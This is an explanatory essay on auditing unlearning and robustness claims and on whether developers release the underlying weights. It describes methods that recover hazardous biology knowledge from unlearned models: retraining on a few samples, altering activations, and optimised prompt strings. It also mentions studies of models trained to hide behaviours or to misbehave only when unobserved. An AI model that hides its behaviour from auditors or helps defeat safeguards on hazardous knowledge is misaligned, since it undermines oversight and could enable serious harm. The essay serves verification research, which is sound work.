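# Why AI developers withhold the model weights behind their unlearning and robustness claims

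## What can an outsider check with the weights that a paper, code or API does not allow?

A large language model is a program that generates text using a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm runs the model on enormous amounts of text and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, examine its internal computations and train it further. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training, and each score in a paper comes from one particular checkpoint.

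Much of what developers report about safety concerns things a model cannot or will not do. They have two main ways of keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model. Data filtering removes chosen material from the training text so that the model never learns it. Unlearning further trains a model that already has the knowledge (the base model) to remove it while leaving the rest alone. A robustness claim is that a model or its safeguards keep working when someone tries to defeat them. It means little until the developer specifies what the attacker can do. The attacker may only be able to send messages, or may have the weights and retrain the model. The most demanding test is an adaptive attack, designed against a particular defence by someone who knows how it works.

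Developers publish many unlearning and robustness claims without the checkpoint that produced the numbers. A developer can let anyone download the checkpoint, keep it private, or choose a gated release, which gives the weights only to applicants who win approval or accept conditions. It can also publish other artifacts, meaning anything beyond the paper that a result depends on, such as code or data. Disputes over the choice often concern marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people can already do with public models and information. A verifier, an outside person or body that tests a developer's claim, first needs to know what each kind of access can show.

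### What a chance score can hide

Unlearning can bring a model's score on a test of hazardous biology close to chance. A common test is the biology part of WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark), which has fewer than 1,300 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so blind guessing gets about 25%. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Zephyr-7B, a small open model, answered 64.4% of the questions correctly before unlearning and 29.9% afterwards.

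A low score after unlearning may mean that the knowledge is gone. It may also remain in the weights as residual knowledge, which the model no longer shows but someone can still recover. Or the model may have lost little more than its habit of picking the right letter on multiple-choice questions. In the Zephyr case, a brief retraining on five harmless examples brought the score back to 62.4%, which points to residual knowledge. If the developer offers the model only as a product with a filter in front of it, the filter alone could cause the low score.

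What an outsider can do about this depends on their access, which comes in roughly five levels. In the table below, an API is an interface through which outsiders send requests to a model that stays on the developer's servers.

| The outsider has | Claim: "the knowledge is gone" | Claim: "the deployed system refuses" |
|---|---|---|
| The paper only | Can judge whether the test was a good one; must take the score on trust | Can see which attacks the developer tried, and which it did not |
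| Code to retrain | Can check whether the method works on a fresh model; cannot settle the state of the developer's own copy | Little, unless the code includes the filters and settings of the live product |
| Queries | Can refute, with a prompt that draws the knowledge out; cannot confirm | Can refute, and can estimate how often the system refuses a given kind of request |
| Retraining through an API | Can try to bring the knowledge back, within limits the developer sets | Can check whether customers who retrain the model thereby undo its refusals |
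| The weights | Can refute most reliably; failed attempts at recovery start to count as evidence of absence | Can test the model without its filters, which is only part of the system |

Researchers call the third level, an API that only takes inputs and returns outputs, black-box access. White-box access means being able to read, and usually change, the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate values the model computes on the way to an answer. Researchers disagree somewhat about where retraining through an API belongs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) lists retraining as possible only with white-box access or a close equivalent. A follow-up that Casper co-wrote, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), counts retraining on one's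 own data as intermediate "grey-box" access, and reserves "white-box" for outsiders who can also choose the training objective. The distinction matters for unlearning because a developer who controls the objective or screens the training data also controls how thoroughly outsiders can test whether the model has unlearned something.

### Why queries cannot show that knowledge is gone

Casper and colleagues argue that a single query can expose a failure, but no finite number of queries can rule failures out without added assumptions, because there are far too many possible inputs to try. Testers therefore choose inputs by rules of thumb, which biases the result. A developer who knows the test can distort the result further by adjusting the model's answers on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. A thousand wrong answers from the biology model therefore show only that those thousand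 phrasings failed to elicit the right ones.

A tester with the weights can compute how each small change to the input moves the model towards the forbidden answer, and use this to search for attacks. A tester limited to queries has to approximate the same information from many outputs or use attacks computed on another model. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were first computed on an open model and then transferred. Access to the weights also lets testers alter the activations directly, which helps with failures that are hard to trigger with text. Testers can also retrain the model, which matters most for the biology example, because abilities that safety training had suppressed have come back after training on a small number of new examples.

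Casper and colleagues also argue that access to a model's internals can provide better evidence that a behaviour is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a model panders to users' politics. Sampling its replies can only accumulate examples of good behaviour. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the user had declared themselves conservative or liberal, the auditor would have better grounds for thinking that the model does not pander in this way. An auditor could similarly check whether the biology model's activations still separate right answers from wrong ones. Casper and colleagues admit that the tools for this are imperfect and that researchers have fully explained only networks doing simple tasks. Testers therefore cannot prove absence even with the weights, but they can make attempts strong enough that failure is informative. An arrangement that allowed the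 same operations without handing over a copy would work as well.

Queries to a commercial product provide even weaker evidence. Charnock and colleagues point out that the product's guardrails can hide the underlying model's capabilities, and that limits on the number of requests may leave too little data for a statistically sound result. A pre-release test with the filters switched off avoids the guardrail problem but requires the developer's cooperation. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside access to the leading developers' systems is often limited to queries, is at the developer's discretion, and rarely begins more than a few weeks before launch.

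### Holding the weights is not enough without a control

The obvious experiment for someone who has the biology model's weights is a relearning test, which retrains the model briefly to see whether the missing knowledge returns faster than a model could learn it from scratch. That comparison is easy to neglect, but it matters because a model can learn the answers from the retraining itself. Feng and colleagues showed this with Phi-1.5, a model released before the TOFU dataset of questions about invented authors was written. They trained it on multiple-choice questions about some of those authors, and its accuracy rose significantly on questions about the others, whom it could not have known about, because regularities in the questions gave away the answers. Without the comparison, a tester who saw the same rise in an unlearned model would have reported residual knowledge.

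A prompt can also leak answers to the model. One attack on unlearned models adds an optimised string of 100 tokens (word fragments) before each question, and it had restored accuracy on the WMDP biology questions to nearly 55%. Feng and colleagues roughly estimated that encoding the answers to 55% of 1,300 four-option questions takes 1,300 × log₂4 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 100 × log₂32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits, so it could in principle have encoded the answers. They then optimised such a string on a copy of a small Llama model that they had deliberately overtrained on the test. Adding the string before each question raised the ordinary copy's score from 39.9% to 53.8%.

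For comparison, the verifier needs to run the same procedure on a model that never had the knowledge. Ideally this would be what Feng and colleagues call the retain model, trained from scratch without the material, but for a large model that means paying for the whole training run again. A developer who filtered the training data and also kept a model trained on the unfiltered data already has a useful comparison. Feng and colleagues also found that relearning tends to need fewer examples when the retraining data have the same format as the data used for unlearning. A verifier who has the checkpoint but doesn't know how the developer made it may therefore run too weak a test and wrongly conclude that the knowledge is gone.

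Unlearning can also mean that particular people's records no longer influence a model, as privacy law may demand. Thudi and colleagues argued in 2022 that nobody can settle such a claim from the weights, because it concerns the model's training history. The biology claim concerns what the model can do, so the weights are the right thing to examine.

### Where queries are enough

A deployed system includes the developer's standing instructions and often separate filters on inputs and outputs, none of which come with the weights. The live product is therefore the better thing to test when the claim is that the deployed system refuses. A single prompt that works refutes a claim that the system always refuses. An outsider can also test claims about rates. If they send 300 requests drawn at random from some pool and the system complies with none, the true compliance rate for that pool is below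 about 1%, at 95% confidence. That figure applies only to the version running that day, and it does not extend to an adaptive attacker, who will not draw requests at random. Charnock and colleagues stress that replication needs continued access to the same model after the developer has moved on to the next.

Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that every auditor should get at least black-box access. They compare this to crash-testing a car, and say that access to the weights would also let the auditor inspect every component. They reason that query results certainly describe the system under test, and that the same audit works on systems of different design, costs less to repeat and exposes fewer trade secrets. They concede that queries are not always sufficient, and suggest treating an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor fixes the claim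 and the tolerable error rates, then works out how much more access the evidence requires. Under this method, the two claims here require different amounts of access. This resolves most of the apparent disagreement with Casper and colleagues, because Cen and Alur have in mind routine compliance checks of what a system does, such as New York City's bias audits of hiring software, whereas "the knowledge is gone" is a claim about what is inside the model.

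Later experiments give mixed evidence for white-box tools. *AuditBench* (2026) measured how often an auditing agent with various tools identified a hidden behaviour, such as flattery or self-promotion, in models trained not to confess it. The best results came from tools that work through queries. Five tools that read activations raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models, but made almost no difference on another. By contrast, *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) tested for bias by intervening on a model's internals, and often found a substantial amount where an input-output test showed little. Neither experiment exactly matches the biology case. An auditor in *AuditBench* does not know what to look for, whereas a verifier of an unlearning claim knows which knowledge is supposed to be missing and can retrain the model to test whether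 it remains.

### Why code does not replace the checkpoint

If a developer publishes its training code, outsiders can train a model themselves, but it may differ from the developer's. Cen and Alur explain that the same data and procedure can yield many different models, depending on factors such as the random starting values of the weights, and that these models may differ in accuracy, fairness or robustness. Researchers call this model multiplicity, or underspecification. Outsiders can therefore use the code to test whether a method tends to work, which can be more useful to science than one good checkpoint, but they cannot use it to establish whether the developer's own biology model has lost its knowledge.

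How much this matters in practice has been hard to measure, because doing so takes many released checkpoints with published scores. Shen and Li (2026), in *Published Unlearning Numbers Move Per Checkpoint*, found two suitable collections, both of image classifiers made to forget part of their training data. These classifiers use batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network using running averages collected from data. The averages ship with the model and affect every output, though they are not trained weights. No release recorded which data had gone into them. Shen and Li left the weights unchanged, recomputed the averages from the data each model was supposed to keep, and measured the published scores again.

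They first required each checkpoint to reproduce its published scores, and 263 did. They then recomputed the averages ten times for each of 221 checkpoints, with fresh samples of data, and counted a score as moved only if all ten results exceeded a margin of 1.2 percentage points, roughly the spread that different random seeds produce. Accuracy on the data the model was meant to forget moved past the margin in 47 of the 221, with a median shift of about 2.2 points among those 47. One method's average shift was equivalent to zero, but 8 of its 45 checkpoints still moved past the margin, so the average would have been no use to someone holding one of those eight.

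The audit does not show that unlearning had failed. Adding the removed data to the sample hardly changed the scores, so Shen and Li attribute the movement to averages that had gone stale as the weights changed. They call their recomputation a second defensible convention, not a correction. It flipped twelve published pass-or-fail verdicts, but only two of those changes held up under all their checks. The effect also does not carry over to the biology example, since the language models that most current unlearning work targets have no such running averages. Checkpoints do, however, make the same kind of discovery possible for those models. For one method, SalUn, the published forgetting scores failed to reproduce on 54 of 55 checkpoints in one part of the collection, while the other scores reproduced normally. A reader of the paper and the code would have had little chance of noticing this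 mismatch, which Shen and Li attribute to a difference in which items the scoring covered.

Language-model researchers who want to compare defences commonly have to rebuild them first, and the rebuilding affects the results. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, studied defences meant to stop people from retraining an openly released model for harmful purposes. Only someone with the weights can test whether such a defence works. The researchers wanted to test six defences on each of four models. Few sets of released checkpoints would cover all those combinations, so they trained the defended models themselves, using the original code where they could get it. They then attacked each one with the same harmful training for longer than usual. In all 72 runs, the model ended up more harmful than it began.

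It is unclear how far these results count against the original defences, because Zloczower and colleagues say their comparison concerns "these particular instantiations of each defense". One of the six, an unlearning method, was designed to remove the WMDP biology knowledge. They adapted it to suppress harmful replies in general and ported it to new models, and they state that the result is not the checkpoint its inventors released. They also used a single random seed throughout, and chose the settings of four defences with the help of the same capability questions that they later used to report results. The inventor of a defence that failed can therefore answer that the copy was poor. The one clear success is also hard to interpret. The Zephyr model defended with a method called VAA stayed harmless throughout but started out much less capable than the undefended model (0.425 against 0.664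 on their scale), and the experiment can't show whether the method or this particular build of it caused the loss.

The consistent results across the 72 runs are still good evidence about defences of this type, and better evidence than any single rebuilt model could give. They don't establish how a checkpoint trained by someone else would perform. Zloczower and colleagues planned to release their code, including the adaptations, but not the defended or attacked models, saying that the work could also help attackers, so anyone who disputes their result will have to rebuild the defences again.

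## How often are the checkpoints behind these claims released?

Zloczower and colleagues had to rebuild the defences they tested. This is common in machine learning, where most papers come out without weights, whatever their subject. A release rate for safety claims therefore means little unless it is compared with the rate for the whole field.

### Machine learning as a whole

Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, counted how many papers offered code and weights between 2021 and 2025 at three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) and two leading computer vision conferences (CVPR and ICCV). They collected about 55,000 accepted papers, extracted the web links, and had a small language model pick the link most likely to lead to the paper's own code. They then copied every code repository they could reach. The same language model judged from each repository's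 files whether it offered weights, with instructions to count only checkpoints of the paper's own method.

Dividing their counts of papers with weights by their counts of accepted papers gives these shares for the three general conferences:

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 166 of 860 (19.3%) | 236 of 1,095 (21.6%) | 341 of 1,584 (21.5%) | 496 of 2,296 (21.6%) | 837 of 3,827 (21.9%) |
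| ICML | 128 of 1,183 (10.8%) | 152 of 1,233 (12.3%) | 259 of 1,865 (13.9%) | 411 of 2,634 (15.6%) | 532 of 3,339 (15.9%) |
| NeurIPS | 328 of 2,334 (14.1%) | 409 of 2,673 (15.3%) | 554 of 3,218 (17.2%) | 848 of 4,037 (21.0%) | 882 of 5,290 (16.7%) |
| All three | 14.2% | 15.9% | 17.3% | 19.6% | 18.1% |

In 2025, fewer than one paper in five came with weights. The share was somewhat higher for vision papers, at 26.0% for CVPR and 25.4% for ICCV.

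Hicsonmez and colleagues describe a marked decline in code release in 2025 and a milder one for weights. In their counts, the share of papers with weights fell at the two vision conferences and NeurIPS but rose slightly at ICLR and ICML.

The NeurIPS fall may also be partly an artefact of the method. The number of NeurIPS papers with no web link dropped from 684 in 2023 to 2 in 2024, and was 34 in 2025. This is probably because NeurIPS papers now end with a checklist whose guidelines link to the conference's code policy. In 2025 the language model found a supposed code link in 5,066 of the 5,290 papers, but 41% of those links led to nothing the researchers could copy, up from 25% a year earlier. If the model often picked the wrong link, the count missed real repositories and any weights in them. Among the NeurIPS repositories the researchers copied, the share with weights fell less, from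 32.4% to 29.4%.

The denominators include theoretical papers that trained no model, so the share is higher among papers that had something to release. But when the researchers compared the language model's answers with human judgement on 100 papers, they found that it slightly over-counted weights. They had tuned their instructions on those same 100 papers, so the error on the rest could be larger, and they lacked the resources to estimate it. The search method can also change such counts substantially. An earlier study that looked for code links only in abstracts found code for about 20% of the papers at the same three conferences in 2024, while Hicsonmez and colleagues, who searched whole papers, found it for about half.

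Counting only papers that published training or test code reduces the distortion from theoretical papers. Among such papers in 2025, at most 43% at ICLR, 36% at ICML and 34% at NeurIPS also published weights, so most did not release the model that produced their results.

### Run, retrain or reimplement

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) sorts papers by how much an outsider would have to rebuild to check them, as part of building a benchmark that measures whether AI agents can reproduce published results. The researchers sampled 1,000 papers from 3,414 NeurIPS 2025 papers with public preprints. An AI classifier read each paper's source files and supplement, identified its central result, and tried to fetch the code, data and weights needed for that result. It fully verified 687 papers. *RECLAIM* reports percentages of those 687, and the numbers of papers below are calculated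 from them.

| Tier | What the authors released | What a stranger must do | Share of the 687 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Code, data and weights | Execute or evaluate the model | 33% (about 227) |
| Retrain | Code and data, no weights | Train the model, then evaluate it | 44% (about 302) |
| Reimplement | No code, though the data are public | Write the method from the paper's description | 13% (about 89) |
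| Outside the tiers | Something needed is inaccessible, or the paper is not empirical | | 10% (about 67) |

The 33% in the Run tier is twice the 16.7% that Hicsonmez and colleagues found for the same conference in the same year, but the two studies measured different things. A paper that only tests someone else's public model has no weights of its own to publish, so Hicsonmez and colleagues would not count it. Salunkhe and colleagues probably put such papers in the Run tier, because a stranger could still run them straight away. If none of the 313 papers that the classifier could not fully verify had released everything, the Run share would drop to about 23% of the sample. The figure for NeurIPS 2025 therefore depends on the definition, but in both studies at least two thirds of the papers lacked a full release.

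The classifier counted anything behind a sign-up form or a permission request as unavailable. This rule matters particularly for safety research, because a developer who gave an unlearned model only to approved applicants would be put in the Retrain tier, along with developers who gave it to nobody.

Salunkhe and colleagues also tested how the missing pieces affect reproduction. They asked each of four AI agents to reproduce one number from each of 100 papers, split almost evenly across the three tiers, within a fixed computing budget. A language model graded the attempts from their logs, and its verdicts agreed fairly well with human graders'. The strongest agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reproduced the number for 14 of 34 Run papers, 9 of 33 Retrain papers and 4 of 33 Reimplement papers.

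The gap between Run and Retrain is what one would expect if withheld weights make checking harder, but a difference of five papers between groups this small could easily be chance, and the papers in the two tiers differ in other ways. The drop at Reimplement is less likely to be chance. All four agents also failed on most Run papers, where they had everything they needed. These failures mostly reflect the agents' limits and don't show that the published results were wrong, but they suggest that checking a result still takes an outsider substantial work even with the right checkpoint.

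### What unlearning papers disclose

Neither study gives a release rate for the weights behind safety claims. Hicsonmez and colleagues sorted their papers into ten topics, including trustworthy, fair and robust machine learning, but that topic is far broader than unlearning or jailbreak defences, and their breakdown by topic covers code, not weights. The RECLAIM shares describe NeurIPS as a whole. A rate for unlearning or for defences would require a separate count.

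The best available evidence is what researchers write in their papers about releasing their models. Researchers who submit to NeurIPS answer sixteen questions about their work, each with yes, no or "N/A" and a short justification. None of the questions is whether they released the trained model. The related questions cover open access to data and code, safeguards for releasing models with a high risk of misuse, and documentation of any new assets. Researchers can therefore answer every question satisfactorily without releasing their unlearned model, and a reader has to piece together what happened to it from the justifications.

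In *Spectral Unlearning*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose adjusting each block of weights as a unit during unlearning, whereas standard methods adjust each weight separately. They report that this also makes forgotten knowledge harder to recover by retraining. They answered yes on access to data and code, and they provide the commands for reproducing every experiment. They answered N/A on safeguards because "Our work does not release any new pre-trained models or datasets". That statement might not cover unlearned versions of public models, but the only new asset they listed was their code.

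Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave similar answers in *RA²* about a method meant to limit collateral damage. Older unlearning methods can make a model answer harmless questions wrongly when they appear near the removed topic. When Ling and colleagues put a hazardous-biology question in front of ordinary exam questions, a model unlearned with RMU, a widely used method, got only 29.4% of the ordinary questions right, against 56.4% without the extra text. With their own method, the model got 43.0% right despite the extra text. They released their code. On safeguards, they stated only that they release no high-risk models, which would not rule out releasing a harmless one. Under new assets, however, they reported no "standalone released assets".

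Many of the published scores in both papers belong to no single checkpoint, because Choi and colleagues averaged their results over three random seeds and Ling and colleagues over ten. The main comparison in *Spectral Unlearning* covers more than a dozen unlearned versions for each of four combinations of model and data, which at three seeds each comes to over 160 trained models. Nobody needs all of them, but anyone who released one or two would also have to publish those models' own scores, because an average can hide large shifts in individual checkpoints, as Shen and Li found with image classifiers.

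Some researchers address release outside the checklist. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that standard unlearning methods mostly change a few dominant directions in a model's internal activations, and that retraining easily reverses those changes, so they designed a method that changes the remaining directions instead. In a discussion of broader impacts they state, "We do not release new model checkpoints, hazardous datasets, or other high-risk assets", though they limit this to the present submission. A few lines earlier they recommend independent audits for anyone who deploys unlearning.

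Their checkpoints would be worth having. They removed hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, retrained it on 80% of the forgotten material, and tested it on the other 20%. The average probability it gave to the right answer was 64.0% before unlearning, 22.8% after unlearning and 26.4% after retraining, which is about chance. They also ran an adaptive attack that used the original model's activations as a guide, and the score rose only from 23.9% to 28.0%. If those results are correct, the method is a considerable improvement on older ones, which lost most of their effect under retraining in the same experiments.

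For now the evidence comes from Xiao and colleagues, who invented the method, and their tests show that a copy rebuilt with a different setting could easily mislead. The method leaves a chosen number of dominant directions alone. The biology score after retraining was 26.4% when that number was eight and 36.7% when it was two. They chose the number by trying several values and looking for low scores after retraining, the same measure they report. They did find similar robustness for every value they tried from four to thirty-two.

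Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) released less for *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning*. Their method uses a model's confident but unsupported statements to locate memorised material, then trains small gates that dampen the internal units responsible. They report that Zephyr-7B's score on the WMDP biology questions fell from 63.4% to 24.8%, and that light retraining took 820 steps to restore most of the lost ability, compared with 290 after an older method. They write that "The implementation is not publicly released" and offer the algorithm, test protocols and settings instead. In RECLAIM's terms this is a Reimplement paper, and an outsider would have to write the method before testing anything. Since the method trains only the gates and leaves the weights of a public model frozen, publishing the gates would let anyone reconstruct the edited model exactly.

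*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) advertises code in its abstract but mentions no checkpoint there. It adds a training step that separates a model's representations of forgotten and retained material, and reports that this improves five existing unlearning methods on every benchmark tested.

The table below compares these papers with the study by Zloczower and colleagues. All six are from 2026, and any of the researchers may release more later.

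| Paper | Claim, and the models behind it | Released or withheld | Reason given with that statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Updating weights in blocks improves forgetting and resists retraining; Llama-3.2 at two sizes | Code released; no new models | None |
| Ling and colleagues | Harmless questions near the removed topic survive unlearning better | Code released; no standalone assets | None |
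| Xiao and colleagues | Retraining recovers little of the removed knowledge; Llama-3.1-8B, with checks on Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B | No new checkpoints | None argued, though the wording groups checkpoints with high-risk assets |
| Zhang and colleagues | Hazardous knowledge falls to about chance; Zephyr-7B | Implementation withheld; algorithm and settings described | None for the implementation; they cite misuse risk for withholding raw harmful outputs |
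| Tang and Khanna | Separating representations improves existing methods; Llama models and Zephyr-7B | Code released; abstract silent on checkpoints | None |
| Zloczower and colleagues | Longer harmful training overcame rebuilt defences; four open models | Code planned; defended and attacked models withheld | The work could also help attackers |

### How much a handful of papers can show

These six papers are too few, and were not chosen at random, so they can't show how often weights are released, or even that unlearning researchers release them less often than others. If unlearning papers came with weights as often as NeurIPS 2025 papers in general (16.7%, by Hicsonmez and colleagues' counts), four chosen at random would all lack weights nearly half the time. At RECLAIM's higher figure of 33%, this would still happen about one time in five. A proper count would take a complete list of unlearning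 and defence papers from one conference, check each for a working link to the weights of the method it describes, and record gated releases separately. Hicsonmez and colleagues' method could do most of this with little effort, with a person checking the results, since there would be far fewer papers than the 55,000 they handled.

Several of these unlearning researchers published their training code without the weights, which lets outsiders test the method but not the model behind the claim. Machine learning companies that don't want to disclose everything often do the opposite, according to Hicsonmez and colleagues. They publish the weights and the code to run them but keep the training code private.

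Outsiders also can't query an unlearned model that exists only on a research group's own machines, unless the group hosts it for them, though they can usually query a company's commercial product. Ling and colleagues' claim about harmless questions concerns the model's behaviour, so an outsider could test it in an afternoon with query access alone.

Conference counts miss commercial products, because companies often make safety claims about them in documents they never submit to a conference. The general release rates therefore don't measure how often companies publish the weights behind those claims. A survey of the claims would have to start from the companies' own announcements and separate models with public weights from safeguards, such as filters, that run only on a company's servers.

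The last column of the table is mostly empty. Only Zloczower and colleagues give a reason for their decision on models, which is the risk of helping attackers. Xiao and colleagues' wording hints at the same reason, but they do not argue for it. For the others, any motive is a guess. They may have worried about misuse, thought that code was enough, or followed the habit of a field in which most papers come without weights and no checklist question prompts authors to explain why.

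## Does leftover hazardous knowledge justify keeping an unlearned model private?

Unlearned models like those of Xiao and colleagues may still hold some hazardous knowledge. If so, publishing the weights gives that knowledge to anyone with the skill to extract it. A company that finds a flaw in a hosted model can patch it or block an account, but it can't recall weights that people have already copied. Attackers can also take their time, so a model that withstands every attack known on its release day may fall to one invented two years later.

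Whether leftover hazardous knowledge justifies withholding a particular model depends on how often the knowledge survives unlearning and how much a copy with that knowledge restored would add to what people can already get.

### How much survives unlearning

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) could attack the exact model behind a published claim because the unlearned Zephyr checkpoint and its base model are public. The paper counts unlearning as a failure if anyone can recover much of the lost accuracy without changing the weights, or by retraining on text that has little to do with the removed knowledge. The researchers also trained two versions of Zephyr, one with another unlearning method (NPO) and one with ordinary training to refuse hazardous questions. The table gives accuracy on the biology questions, where the untreated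 model scored 64.4%.

| | RMU, public checkpoint | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| After retraining on ten samples about topics the model was meant to keep | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| With altered activations and unchanged weights | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| With an optimised string before each question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |

The five examples that brought the public checkpoint back to 62.4% came from the text that RMU had targeted, so they could have retaught the model something. The ten samples in the table did not come from that text, and they worked almost as well. Łucki and colleagues conclude that unlearning mostly obscures knowledge, as refusal training does. They also caution that recovering a multiple-choice score does not necessarily recover a useful assistant. With the optimised string, the RMU model could hold a conversation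 again, but its answers to the hazardous questions were often wrong and overconfident.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) starts from a definition of removal. If unlearning has removed a model's knowledge of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, the weights afterwards should look the same, apart from random variation, whichever year is correct. Formally, I(U(θ), Y) = 0, where θ stands for the weights before unlearning, U for the unlearning process, Y for the answer, and I for mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

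Nobody can compute this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger approximated it. They collected facts that can't be inferred from one another, unlearned all of them, retrained the model on four fifths, and tested it on the remaining fifth. The retraining cannot teach the tested facts, but it may undo whatever was hiding them. They applied this to three unlearning methods, mainly on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and to four kinds of facts, including dates of twentieth-century events and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. For every method that left the model's other abilities largely intact, the unlearned model's score after retraining was at least 88% of the original model's score after the same retraining.

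That 88% ratio overstates how much knowledge survived because it doesn't correct for guessing. Suppose the original model gets 65% on four-option questions. A model that knew nothing would score about 25% by guessing, a ratio of 38%. A model at the 88% ratio would score about 57%, which is roughly 80% of the original's margin over chance, so most of the knowledge would still be there.

Further training can also undo newer methods. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, a February 2026 preprint, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues ran relearning tests on ten existing defences, most of them applied to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They counted the training steps each model needed to pass 60% on the WMDP biology questions, and repeated the test at several training speeds. Several defences kept the model below 60% for the full 510 steps at the slowest speed, but every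 one of them failed at a faster speed, and an attacker can choose the speed. At the fastest, the treated Llama models needed about 20 to 70 steps on average, compared with 10 for the untreated Llama. A model whose developers had filtered hazardous biology out of its training data took the longest, at about 126 steps.

These tests show that the defences don't stop a person who retrains the model. The tests are weaker evidence that the unlearned models still held the knowledge, because retraining also raised the untreated Llama from 48.2% to above 60%, so it must have taught that model some answers or some skill with the format. The gap between the unlearned models and the filtered one suggests leftover knowledge, though the filtered model also differs from Llama in other ways.

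The work by Xiao and colleagues came out after those tests, and it is the best evidence on the other side. Besides the biology results, they tested hacking knowledge with Deeb and Roger's design. The original model scored 57.6%. A model unlearned with RMU went from 28.7% to 54.6% after retraining, whereas their best variant went only from 25.9% to 31.6%. They explain this with an approximate formula for how much of the change along one direction in the model's activations retraining reverses:

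1 − exp(−c σ² T)

Here σ² is how much the activations vary along that direction, T is the number of retraining steps, and c is a constant. The number of steps needed to undo a change is therefore proportional to 1/σ², which is why their method avoids the directions with the largest variance. The formula alone implies only a delay, since its value approaches 1 for every direction as T grows. They also argue that, even with unlimited retraining, the training signals along the low-variance directions would largely cancel out.

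Complete removal might not be enough either. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues give a small example in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026). A model should return its input, which is +1 or −1, but instead returns the input multiplied by a. At a = 0 it always returns 0, so its output contains no information about the right answer. Its squared-error loss, ½(a − 1)², has a slope of −1 at a = 0, so one training step of size 1 moves a to 1 and makes every answer correct. The model could learn the answer immediately because the input already supplied everything needed. In a large model, the general biology that unlearning deliberately spares might make hazardous knowledge similarly quick to relearn. Rosati and colleagues say their result limits what a developer can guarantee by removing information, but does not show that unlearning or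 filtering is useless.

### The circle

Releasing a model with dangerous abilities that nobody else has published is safe only if the unlearning worked, and perhaps not even then, given the October result. Outsiders can best check whether it worked by retraining the model, which usually requires the weights. A developer who withholds the weights because dangerous knowledge may remain is therefore refusing an outside check on its unlearning claim because that claim may be false.

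A developer that withholds an unlearned model because hazardous knowledge may remain has conceded some doubt about the unlearning, though perhaps not much. Someone who is 95% sure that the knowledge is gone may still reasonably refuse to publish the weights if being wrong could lead to many deaths, but they should report that doubt along with the claim. A developer contradicts itself if it announces that the knowledge is gone and then cites leftover knowledge as the reason for secrecy. It can avoid this by claiming only that its hosted model does not answer hazardous questions, which is consistent with believing that the weights are dangerous.

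The inventors of RMU did not keep their unlearned model private. According to Łucki and colleagues, they reported that retraining easily disabled RMU, yet outsiders could still download a checkpoint. The inventors had also reported that RMU resisted some attacks that use the weights. Łucki and colleagues overcame that resistance with stronger versions of the same kind of attack, which they could develop because they had the checkpoint.

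Outsiders might sometimes be able to retrain a model without having its weights. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five small models to misbehave only when told that nobody would review their replies. Ten kinds of prompting attack could not distinguish these models from well-behaved controls. But when Kane and colleagues retrained just 5% of each model's parameters on examples of the bad behaviour, the models that already had the behaviour learned it faster than the controls. They note that companies could adapt their existing retraining APIs for such audits. The experiments tested for hidden habits, not hidden knowledge, and did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit. Still, relearning tests work on a similar principle, and supervised access of this kind would make it easier for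 outsiders to check an unlearned model for leftover knowledge while its weights stay private.

### What a release would add

A rough formula makes the marginal risk easier to judge. Let p be the chance that an attacker recovers the knowledge from the unlearned model. Let H(base) be the harm they could do with the untreated model, and H(public) the harm they could do with the best models and information already available. The marginal risk of release is then about

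p × (H(base) − H(public)),

or zero if the public alternatives are at least as good. The formula ignores partial recovery, but it separates two questions that people often run together. Unlearning changes only p. If the base model is public, the bracket is zero and p doesn't matter.

| | Weak hazardous capability | Strong hazardous capability |
|---|---|---|
| Base model public | Almost no added risk, because anyone who wants the knowledge can download the base model | Almost none from the unlearned copy; the developer took the risk when it published the base model |
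| Base model private | Little, if public models are about as capable | Possibly a great deal, because the unlearning is the main barrier |

Zephyr belongs in the top left cell. The highest score Łucki and colleagues recovered from the unlearned model was 64.7%, while the original, which anyone can download, scores 64.4%. The same reasoning applies to the unlearned Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Zephyr models in the 2026 papers, because their base models are all open. Leftover knowledge is a poor reason to withhold those checkpoints unless, for example, the developer has withdrawn the base model or gave the unlearned copy new abilities in the same round of training.

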